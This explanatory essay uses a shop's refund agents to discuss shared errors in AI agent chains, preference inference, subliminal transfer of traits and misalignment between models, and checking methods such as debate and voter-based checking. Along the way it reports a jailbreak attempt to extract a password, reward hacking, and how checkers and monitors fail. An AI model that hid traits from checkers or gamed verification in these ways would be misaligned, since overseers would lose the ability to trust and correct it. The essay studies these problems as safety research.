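Sending the brief again helps only if the brief was right. If the owner misstated the goal, or the manager wrote it down wrongly, every agent can confirm that its copy of the brief is intact and still refuse the kettle customer. To detect such an error, someone has to compare the chain's work with something the error hasn't affected.

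### Errors that pass every check

A code can't detect an error that turns one codeword into another. In the code made from five test claims, the codewords were 00000 (Scan), 11100 (Receipt), 00111 (Courier) and 11011 (Thirty days). Mistakes can change a set of five answers in 31 ways, and three of these turn any codeword into another. For example, a subagent with the Receipt reading that answers the first three claims wrongly looks like one with the Scan reading. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, these undetectable errors would occur in 0.17% of tests. More test claims could make them rarer.

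Extra claims don't help if the owner misstated the goal before it was encoded, because a longer code would only deliver the wrong policy more reliably. Suppose the owner mistakenly says that the shop pays only for goods that have come back. The manager correctly takes this as the Scan reading, and every subagent answers 00000.

Common-mode errors have the same effect further down the chain, and a shared model is only one cause. Three screening agents that read the same faulty brief will all repeat its error, even if they run on models from different companies. Agents that rely on the warehouse database will all miss a parcel that never reached the warehouse. A builder who wants independent opinions has to ask where each agent got its instructions, training and evidence.

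### Clocks that agree on the wrong time

Computer networks have a similar problem with time. Each computer's clock runs slightly fast or slow, so the computers compare clocks and adjust them. *Gradient Clock Synchronization with Practically Constant Local Skew* (Lenzen, 2025) distinguishes three measures of error. Local skew is the largest difference between neighbouring clocks, global skew the largest between any two clocks, and real-time skew the largest between any clock and the true time. Local skew is never more than global skew, which is never more than twice the real-time skew. But the real-time skew can be very large while the other two are close to zero.

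For example, a cheap quartz clock may be wrong by about one part in a million. If every clock in a network runs fast by that amount, they will all be about 32 seconds ahead after a year, and comparing them won't reveal the error. If the clocks' speeds vary independently, averaging 100 of them would typically reduce the error to about 3 seconds after a year, but the error would keep growing. Lenzen's model sets no limit on this growth unless at least one computer has an outside signal, such as GPS. *Self-stabilising Byzantine Clock Synchronisation is Almost as Easy as Consensus* (2017), which studies networks with faulty or malicious members, also assumes a true time that the computers can't read. Only the people analysing the network use it, much as only the hypothetical referee knows whether a manager has achieved its goal.

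Comparisons between neighbours can even hide a large disagreement inside the network. Lenzen describes a ring of computers in which one link gives a wrong measurement of the difference between its two clocks. If there are ten computers and the error is 10 milliseconds, they can at best spread it evenly, so that every pair of neighbours measures a difference of 1 millisecond. Nine of these measurements are correct, but the two clocks on the faulty link are really 9 milliseconds apart. All ten links look the same, so the computers can't identify the faulty one without prior information that some links are more accurate.

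Lenzen connects a network to an outside signal by treating true time as an extra computer that never adjusts its clock. The guaranteed limit on every clock's error is proportional to the diameter of the enlarged network, which is the number of links between its two most distant members. Suppose ten agents stand in a line and the owner speaks only to the first. Counting the owner, the diameter is ten. It falls to five if the owner also compares decisions with the last agent, and to two if the owner compares decisions with all ten. Nobody has proved a similar limit for goals, but the clock result suggests that an owner who reads the manager's brief should also look at some of the final decisions.

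An outside signal can fail too. *Why a Global Time is Needed in a Dependable SoS* (2014) recommends synchronising clocks both to an outside signal, which keeps them accurate in the long run, and to each other, which keeps them usable when that signal drops out. *G-SINC* (2022), a design for synchronising clocks across a large network, limits how fast a bad outside signal can pull the clocks away from true time, and the clocks return to the signal once it is correct again. Similarly, subagents could keep following an agreed policy while the owner is on holiday, and a single strange message from the owner's account needn't change every decision at once.

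The comparison with clocks has two weaknesses, though. The agents' reports can move the owner's views towards the agents' own, whereas a wrong clock has no effect on the true time. A GPS receiver also gives the time directly, while someone has to infer what the owner wants from the owner's decisions.

### One set of decisions, two opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. They model a person as two parts. A reward function *R* represents the person's goal by scoring each action in each situation. A planner *p* turns that goal into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour, called a policy, is π = *p*(*R*).

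An observer sees the policy π and has to work out both the planner *p* and the goal *R*. For any policy and any goal, some planner connects the two, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the goal is. The theorem means that behaviour alone doesn't identify the goal.

Suppose the owner pays the kettle claim and refuses a claim with a forged receipt. At least four accounts fit both decisions.

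| Account of the owner | Goal | How the owner chooses | What a competent agent with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pay honest customers and refuse forgers | Takes the best action | Pay honest customers and refuse forgers |
| Perverse | Refuse honest customers and pay forgers | Takes the worst action | Refuse honest customers and pay forgers |
| Indifferent | None | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
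| Self-imitating | Do whatever the owner does | Takes the best action | Copy the owner, mistakes included |

The sensible and perverse accounts predict the same decisions from the owner because the perverse account's two reversals cancel out. If −*p* is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The difference matters only when an agent starts to act on the goal it infers. An agent that believed the perverse account and wanted to help would refuse the kettle customer.

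More observations wouldn't settle the matter, because Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They also show that whatever an agent does, some goal consistent with the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss of value at least half the largest loss possible under any combination of goal and action.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

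Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. By that measure, the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one, though it looks needlessly complicated. "Take the lowest-scoring action" is no longer than "take the highest-scoring action", and reversing all the scores adds only a few symbols. Scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence therefore does little to rule out the perverse account.

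The indifferent and self-imitating accounts may be simpler than the truth. A short addition to a program for the owner's behaviour is enough to produce either one. A realistic account has to separate the owner's wishes from the owner's biases, and biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. Mindermann and Armstrong also found that measures of simplicity that count a program's running time don't remove the problem.

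One reply is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity has worked well. Physicists explain events by a starting state and a set of laws, and someone could always propose an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. If the brain really does contain something like goals and a planner, the realistic account of a person may be complicated and still be the shortest explanation of the person's behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this is unlikely, but they offer it as a conjecture, not a proof.

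The reply weakens their case against simplicity, but it doesn't solve the agent's problem. A physicist can often stop once the predictions are right, but an agent that serves the owner also has to decide which parts of the owner's behaviour to help with and which to treat as mistakes, and equally good predictions can lead to opposite answers. Armstrong's later essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* states that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

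Looking inside an agent can sometimes help show what its goal is. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her two kings and the shared cards give her a full house that only one possible hand could beat. Bob has bet very confidently, and Alice calls. She may be calling because she wants the money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and expects to lose. Her call fits both goals, but a program for the first would estimate her chances of winning from the cards and call if they were above 50%, while a program for the second would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they were below 50%.

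This gives builders of AI agents an option they don't have with people, since they can record everything a model computes. But the method works only if the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning, and finding out what a model's internal activity represents is a hard problem.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

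For example, suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the owner wants to pay the kettle claim and that the owner wants to refuse it. The owner then pays. If the agent assumes that the owner acts on their wishes 90% of the time, the odds are now 9 to 1 that the owner wanted to pay. If it assumes that the owner acts against their wishes 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 that the owner wanted to refuse. After three such payments, the odds are 729 to 1 for the same opposite conclusions, so more data only makes the agent surer of whichever conclusion its assumption led to.

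The observer can also assume that people are irrational in particular ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that behaviour can reveal more about a person's goal when the observer has a correct model of how that person goes wrong. If the manager knows that the owner tends to refuse doubtful claims late at night, a payment at midnight is especially strong evidence that the owner thought the customer deserved it. But an observer who wrongly assumes that the person is rational can make a worse guess than one who ignores the behaviour.

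Telling the agents in words doesn't avoid the difficulty, because in this theory a statement is one more piece of behaviour. In practice, a language model will almost certainly take "I want honest customers to be paid" at face value, since it has learned from text by people who would do the same. The perverse account is therefore more useful for proving that some assumption is necessary than for predicting how a subagent will go wrong. The agents are more likely to mistake one of the owner's bad habits for something the owner wants. The owner can reduce that risk by marking which past decisions they considered carefully, so that the agents don't learn from the rushed ones.

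### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Agents can also share an error because one of them learned from another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that favoured a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers kept only the properly formatted lists of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student often came to favour the same animal. The researchers also showed that misalignment can spread in a similar way.

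The effect comes from training, so it becomes a risk if the shop fine-tunes a cheap screening model on the manager's old output, or trains a checker on the output of the agent it will check. Either model could pick up a bias that no one reading the training data would notice. A subagent that only reads a brief doesn't run this risk.

Faithful paraphrases of ordinary text can also transmit a trait, as number sequences can. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students that learned from such paraphrases increased their preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the trait, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. A filter that checks meaning can't stop this, because the meaning is correct. Similarly, a phase flip passes both parity checks of the three-qubit code because those checks test for a different kind of error.

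Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Without this training, the rate was 8.9%.

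Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced the effect while training all of a model's weights, so it doesn't require adapters. It also doesn't require teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture, although earlier work had suggested that they needed the same base model. But sharing a base model made a large difference in the number-sequence tests. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those that did was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

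*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the gap to the student copying a direction in the teacher's internal activity that is partly specific to the teacher's model, so a different model picks up less of the trait. But Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for using the same model as teacher and student when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. With that method, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Choosing a checker from another company probably reduces the risk of a shared bias, but some risk remains if the checker learned from the same teacher.

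The student may also acquire a trait that differs from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how 30 colour preferences passed between models, and found that a student's preference for another colour sometimes grew more than its preference for the teacher's colour. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known faults could miss such a trait.

### A bias that survives ten generations

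In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of models. In each chain, they trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the teacher's number sequences. They repeated the second step, using each student as the next teacher, until they had ten generations of students. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. The three chains aren't typical, because the researchers chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable sequences.

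When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction associated with owls on all 20 test questions. A developer who checked only the students' answers without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. The researchers then took the difference between each tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activity. At the strongest dose, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of answers on average across the three chains, even without the system prompt.

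The last test requires only an untouched copy of the original model, not access to the teacher. That copy serves as the outside reference, since comparing the students with one another would have shown only that they agreed. The shop could save a copy of the original model before fine-tuning a screening agent, then give both versions the same claims, using the system prompt that the agent will have at work. The comparison would show what the training had changed, but someone would still have to decide whether the change was good. It would also miss any bias that the original model already had.

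### Storing values in preserved minds

If agents can pick up faults from one another, it might be safer to record the principal's values once and consult that record whenever a question arises. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would let an institution keep detailed values intact for millions of years.

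In Forethought's view, written records contain too little detail to show how an institution's founders would judge a new case. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Error-correcting codes would protect it from small hardware faults, and copies in distant places from local disasters. When a new case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a judgement.

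This is a convincing answer to copying errors. Forethought acknowledges that the codes require discrete data and assume that errors are independent, which holds well for small faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer. It also recognises that values might drift even if every bit is correct. Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a mind that runs as written still learns new facts, which may change what it values. Starting from a fresh copy each time limits how much the mind can learn.

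The proposal is weaker against errors that every copy shares. If the AI system misunderstood its founders before anyone stored it, the codes will preserve that misunderstanding too. Forethought treats giving an AI system the intended goals as a separate problem, which it considers solvable with enough time and investment. It also suggests a vote among copies with slightly different experiences, but this would remove only random drift.

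The fresh copy also depends on whoever explains the case to it. Forethought suggests giving several copies different summaries that order the arguments differently, then letting the copies discuss the result. This should help when the summaries draw on different evidence. If all the summaries come from a warehouse database that omits lost parcels, the copies will probably agree to refuse the kettle customer.

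An institution could even keep its values stable by refusing to examine them, which would make it consistent but not necessarily right. Forethought notes that incoherent values might survive if the institution prevented progress in philosophy. Its claim is about what would be feasible, and it warns that stable institutions with badly chosen values could threaten humanity's future.

### Telling a change of mind from an error

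A stored copy of the shop's owner from January would reflect only what the owner thought then. Suppose that in March the manager receives a message from the owner's account saying to stop accepting the courier's confirmation that a parcel is lost. The owner may have discovered that someone at the courier company was selling false confirmations, a screening agent may have exaggerated the amount of fraud in its weekly report, or a stranger may have got into the owner's account. The instruction is the same in each case, so its content can't show whether the change is legitimate.

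Forethought proposes three signs that a stored mind's values have drifted after it received new information, and the shop could check the owner for them. One sign is that the new judgement plainly contradicts the original values. This works for a mind whose job is to preserve those values, but a living owner is entitled to contradict what they said before, so a contradiction shows that something has changed but not whether the change is an error.

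Another sign is that an earlier version of the mind, after hearing a faithful summary of the later version's reasoning, is confident that the later version has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. The January owner would probably approve of the new instruction after hearing about the false confirmations, but would also approve after reading the exaggerated report unless someone had checked the figures. The test can also raise false alarms. An owner who spends a week answering upset customers may become more generous in a way that a summary wouldn't convey to their earlier self.

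The remaining sign is that the judgement depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the mind heard the arguments. People often fail this test. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that changing the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. But a consistently misleading report can pass the test, because it may have the same effect whatever order the owner reads it in.

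Mindermann and Armstrong's theory suggests a more formal test. In an appendix, they consider an agent that can change how a person behaves, for example through manipulative advertising or brain surgery. They say the agent has overridden the person's goal if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves that goal badly. Manipulative advertising does this by leading people away from what they want, whereas informative advertising helps them get it.

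To apply this definition, the agent must already know the person's goal. It can't infer the goal from the person's later behaviour, because that behaviour fits both a new goal pursued well and the old goal pursued badly. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their goal. An agent that applied the definition literally could justify taking control from an owner who sometimes makes mistakes. The shop's agents therefore shouldn't decide whether the owner's change of mind is genuine.

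Looking at how the change came about seems more promising. Forethought suggests that a good institution might resist every influence except a few it has endorsed in advance, such as voting or moral reflection. The owner could likewise decide in January how any later change must happen. Small changes could take effect at once. For a large one, the manager would list the recent claims that the new policy would have decided differently. The owner would then confirm the change by phone the next day, after seeing fraud figures from the payment provider rather than from the screening agent. The agents would treat any large change made another way as an error.

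Under this arrangement, the policy can change, but the agents protect the procedure for changing it. Similarly, timekeepers announce months ahead when they will add a leap second, an occasional one-second adjustment to official time, so that network operators don't mistake it for a fault.

The procedure delays genuine changes. If false confirmations cost the shop £500 a day, a one-day delay costs £500. The procedure also can't protect an owner who was misled outside the shop, since that owner will confirm the change in good faith. The manager should therefore keep the old policy on file with the owner's reason for replacing it. If the courier later shows that the confirmations were real, the owner will know which decision to reverse and which customers to pay.

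## Make checking cheaper than the work

An owner who had to redo every refund decision to check it would gain nothing by delegating. In *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought, and that error correction can work wherever this is true. People make mistakes at every scale, from a missing word to a whole program built on a false assumption, but Irving argues for this reason that much more intelligent AI systems will not make even stranger ones.

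The argument draws on P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture that computers can't quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. Judging a refund may not be one of those problems, though.

Irving also cautions that "error" is a vague idea for humanlike thinking, and that defining it in general would amount to specifying AI formally. This matters a great deal for goals, because a complete definition of a wrong refusal would likewise be a complete statement of what the shop's owner wants. But Irving thinks the worst errors often happen because the people who could act on them don't hear from those who recognise them. The kettle customer knows that the refusal is wrong, but this doesn't help the manager if nobody passes on the complaint.

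### Checking a multiplication

The standard example of a check that takes less computation than the work itself is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix products, published in 1977. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a shop could multiply two of them to work out how much it owes its customers. Suppose one customer returns a kettle and two lamps, and a hotel returns three kettles and four lamps. The shop refunds £30 plus £5 postage for each kettle and £20 plus £4 postage for each lamp. Table *A* holds the quantities, table *B* holds the refunds, and their product *AB* holds what each customer should get.

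| | Correct price refund | Correct postage refund | Subagent's price refund | Subagent's postage refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | £70 | £13 | £70 | £13 |
| Hotel | £170 | £31 | £170 | £37 |

To test the subagent's table *C*, the manager picks a random column *x* of 0s and 1s and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If *x* is (1, 1), *Bx* adds price and postage for each product, giving £35 and £24. Multiplying by the quantities gives totals of £83 for the customer and £201 for the hotel. The subagent's rows add up to £83 and £207, so the hotel's row is wrong. If *x* is (1, 0), the test covers only prices and misses the error. The manager would catch the error with two of the four possible columns.

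Each trial catches a wrong table with probability at least 1/2. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in column *j*. The entry of *Dx* in the same row is *dx*ⱼ plus terms that don't depend on *x*ⱼ. Whatever those terms add up to, the total can be zero for at most one of *x*ⱼ = 0 and *x*ⱼ = 1, which are equally likely. The chance that twenty independent trials all miss the error is less than one in a million.

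Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables the ordinary way takes about *n*³ steps, while each trial of the check takes about 3*n*². With 1,000 rows and columns, the multiplication takes a billion steps and twenty trials take 60 million, about 6% as many.

The test result also works as a syndrome, because *A*(*Bx*) − *Cx* = *Dx* depends on the errors and not on the correct amounts. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gąsieniec, Levcopoulos and colleagues, 2016) uses this to repair the table. If only one entry is wrong, testing with a column of 1s identifies its row, and recomputing that row corrects it. This can fail when two errors in the same row cancel. If the subagent had also made the hotel's price refund £6 too low, the total would have been right. The paper's randomised methods avoid such cancellations and correct up to *k* wrong entries in roughly *n*² + *kn* steps, ignoring logarithmic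 factors.

This is possible because arithmetic defines the correct product exactly. The test doesn't check whether the price list is right or whether the hotel should get its postage back. An exact definition also doesn't guarantee a fast test. Suppose the shop wants the cheapest delivery route through any of several depots. The calculation then adds two costs for each depot and takes the minimum. Checking the resulting table seems to be about as hard as calculating it. Gąsieniec and colleagues report that a check substantially faster than *n*³ exists for such tables only if an equally fast method exists for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network.

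### Programs that supply their own evidence

From 1988, Manuel Blum and colleagues extended the idea from multiplication to programs in general. A program checker examines one result at a time, so nobody has to prove that the program is always right. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* illustrates the effort this saves with a 1,000-line compiler optimisation, whose full proof took a 10,000-line script and more than a year of an expert's work.

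A program can make its results easier to check by producing extra output called a certificate. Suppose a program sorts 10,000 refund claims by date. A checker can confirm the order in one pass, but confirming that no claim has disappeared or been replaced is about as hard as sorting, unless the program also lists each claim's position in the original file. With that list as the certificate, the checker can confirm in a second pass that every position appears exactly once and that each claim matches the original at that position.

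Checkers don't always save work. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) points out that some early ones rerun the program on altered inputs, so they can take longer than the original calculation. But checkers can verify answers to problems far too hard for them to solve. *Identifying an Honest EXPᴺᴾ Oracle Among Many* (2015) describes how research on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover, produced efficient checkers for some extremely hard classes of problem.

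*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same principle to a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer. The person bases the decision only on checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim, so the persuasiveness of an explanation doesn't count. If three independent checks each pass a false claim at most 10% of the time, all three pass it at most 0.1% of the time.

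When a subagent at the shop pays a claim, it can supply a certificate by citing the number of the posting receipt and the line of the policy that accepts receipts. The manager can check both without reading the correspondence. Refusals are harder to check, and wrong refusals are what the owner most wants to prevent. A refusal depends on an absence of evidence, which the subagent can't cite, so the manager would have to look everywhere the subagent should have looked.

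Some facts also can't be certified this way. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) observes that a program can check a proof or test code even if its author found it by a lucky guess. But what someone has learned from experience can't be derived from axioms and definitions. To find out whether the courier lost the kettle, for example, the manager has to rely on records and witnesses.

### Giving another system the job of finding the error

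In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge with less ability or time decides between them. The hope is that the judge only has to settle the one point that decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge might have to read. In a method called cross-examination, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. For a computation made of *s* simple logical operations, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, so an honest Bob can point to it, whereas he has nothing to point to if every step is right. But Alice, Bob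 and the judge must all know in advance which function Alice should be computing and the rule for each step.

Ordinary arguments don't divide so neatly, and a dishonest debater can build a long one containing a mistake that the opponent can't find in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoided it for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any small part, but its guarantee held only on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gave a guarantee for each question.

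Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are wrong. A random sample of ten of the 66 will include a wrong one about 96% of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 do, a single wrong paper is enough to overturn the claim, and a random sample of ten would include that paper only 20% of the time. In the new protocol, Bob can object that an argument like the second one is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

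Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same arguments if it treats each human judgement only as a yes or no. Doing substantially better would therefore require assuming something about how people judge.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In three pairs, adding a critic made the weaker model a better judge of the stronger model's answers, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had the critic's remarks to summarise. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too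 few to establish a rule, but a manager can easily measure whether a critic spots errors better than the judge before using it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI advocate didn't improve it. Accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief. Even after reading a debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

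Debate may be more useful in training. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training models through debate makes them less likely to earn high scores without doing the task properly. But a correct verdict is a limited goal, because a debate can also convey other information that influences the judge and that the rules don't control. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the debate reaches the right answer through accurate statements.

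### Vote, and try again

A manager can also check the same response many times. Watts and Sokol studied a method they call repeated checking with regeneration in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026). One model writes a response, and *n* checkers, each a separate call to a model, vote on it. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the response. Otherwise, the model writes a new one and the checkers vote again.

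If each checker approves a response with probability *a*, the response passes with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*^*i* (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers from *n*. Call this probability *G* for good responses and *W* for bad ones. If a share *b* of all responses are bad, and one check costs *r* times as much as writing a response, then

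failure rate = *bW* / (*bW* + (1 − *b*)*G*)

average cost = (1 + *nr*) / (*bW* + (1 − *b*)*G*),

with the cost measured in multiples of the cost of writing one response. The failure formula is Aksu's rule for checkers in another form, since passing the vote multiplies the odds that a response is good by *G*/*W*.

Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks with six checkers. In one task, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, a customer tried to trick a GPT-3.5 Turbo chatbot into revealing a password.

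| | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Cost of one check, relative to writing a response | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| Chance that a checker approves a good response | 73% | 95% |
| Chance that a checker approves a bad response | 21% | 18% |
| Predicted failure rate with checking | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Measured failure rate with checking | 15.6% | 3.2% |

Each released maths answer cost about 6.6 times as much as a single unchecked response. In the password task, a check cost more than the work, and each released response cost about 11 times as much as an unchecked one. The checkers were still worth having if a leaked password would be expensive, because they were good at telling good responses from bad ones.

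The paper gives the approval threshold as four out of six, but the system probably released responses with three approvals. The paper's formulas yield the predicted 15.5% and 2.2% with a threshold of three, but about 3.7% and 0.35% with four. The model also wrote 2,405 maths responses to get 1,000 released, close to the roughly 2,340 expected with three approvals and well below the 3,180 expected with four. Both tasks used old models and a single test prompt, so the results demonstrate the method but are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

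Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending rises, provided that some good response wins approval more often than every bad one. From their samples, they estimate that reaching a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked response in the maths task and 160 times as much in the password task. Those estimates are hard to trust, because samples of 50 or 100 responses can't rule out a rare bad response that checkers tend to approve. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that a good response wins approval most often with so many possible responses.

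Suppose 80% of the screening agent's decisions are good, and each checker approves them 80% of the time. Another 19% are obviously bad, and each checker approves them 20% of the time. The remaining 1% are bad refusals that cite the missing warehouse scan so convincingly that each checker approves them 90% of the time. Requiring five checkers to approve unanimously reduces the failure rate among approved decisions from 20% to 2.2%. Requiring 20 raises it to 12%, and requiring 40 raises it to 58%, because each checker is more likely to approve a convincing refusal than a good decision. Changing the number of checkers or the number of approvals required can't bring the rate below about 1.2%.

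### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that checking a solution isn't generally easier than finding one. The conjecture P ≠ NP compares checking with solving only for problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that most problems have such solutions. For some problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

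Several people replied that a manager doesn't have to accept whatever a subagent submits. If a program is too hard to follow, the manager can send it back and ask for a simpler one or for a proof. Critics also distinguished finding a fault from confirming it. A security hole may take weeks to find, but once another AI system has pointed it out, a programmer can usually confirm it quickly.

Wentworth doubts that everyday experience supports this optimism. People tend to outsource the tasks that are easiest to check, and they would rarely notice the faults that are hardest to recognise. Reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which makes the optimistic case, gives the example of a website like Instagram. Engineers need years to write the code, but anyone can quickly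 check whether the site works. That quick check would not show whether the site protects its users' passwords, though.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of a wider disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking is easy in general. If it were, Wentworth writes, delegation would be viable in a deep and general sense.

The replies are persuasive about individual faults, because a claim like "This customer posted the kettle, and here is the receipt" is easy to check. Wentworth's objection is stronger against claims that no fault exists, such as "this policy never refuses anyone who is owed money", because checking them means ruling out every possible exception. Correcting every reported fault doesn't establish that none remain.

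How much this matters depends on whether the mistake repeats. If the manager has a 30% chance of catching each wrong refusal, independently of the others, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten. A shop can operate with that level of detection, but a 30% chance of catching a mistake would be a poor safeguard for a single irreversible decision.

### Checkers that reject good work

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three ways a language model can be better at checking than at generating. It may recognise a fact that it can't recall, check a solution that it can't compute, or prefer writing that is better than its own. The paper studied the first by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and they retained recognition better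 than recall during later training on unrelated facts.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked, but they accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If the shop trained a checker on one refund policy and then on another, the checker might therefore approve decisions made under either. The training texts included no statements that the old answers were wrong, so it would be sensible to add them when a policy changes.

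Writing the standard for a check is a different skill from applying it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models could judge fairly well whether a program was correct. When the same models wrote test suites, the suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models had added requirements that weren't in the task. The models had one attempt and no time to reason. Reasoning closed the gap on a simpler task with an explicit rule, but it helped only one of two models write better test suites.

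Reviewing the standard doesn't easily fix it. Models asked to review lists of acceptable answers noticed wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see "a handwritten note" in a list of valid evidence and object to it, but nothing in the list shows that the courier's confirmation is missing.

Chen and colleagues found a simple remedy. They discarded any test suite that rejected a program known to be correct, which reduced wrongful rejections from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less but left only 5% to 39% of the suites. They then recovered many of the others by running a correct program and replacing the expected results that the model had got wrong, which gave them 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. The shop's owner could apply the same remedy by trying each new checker on a few claims that the owner has already decided to pay.

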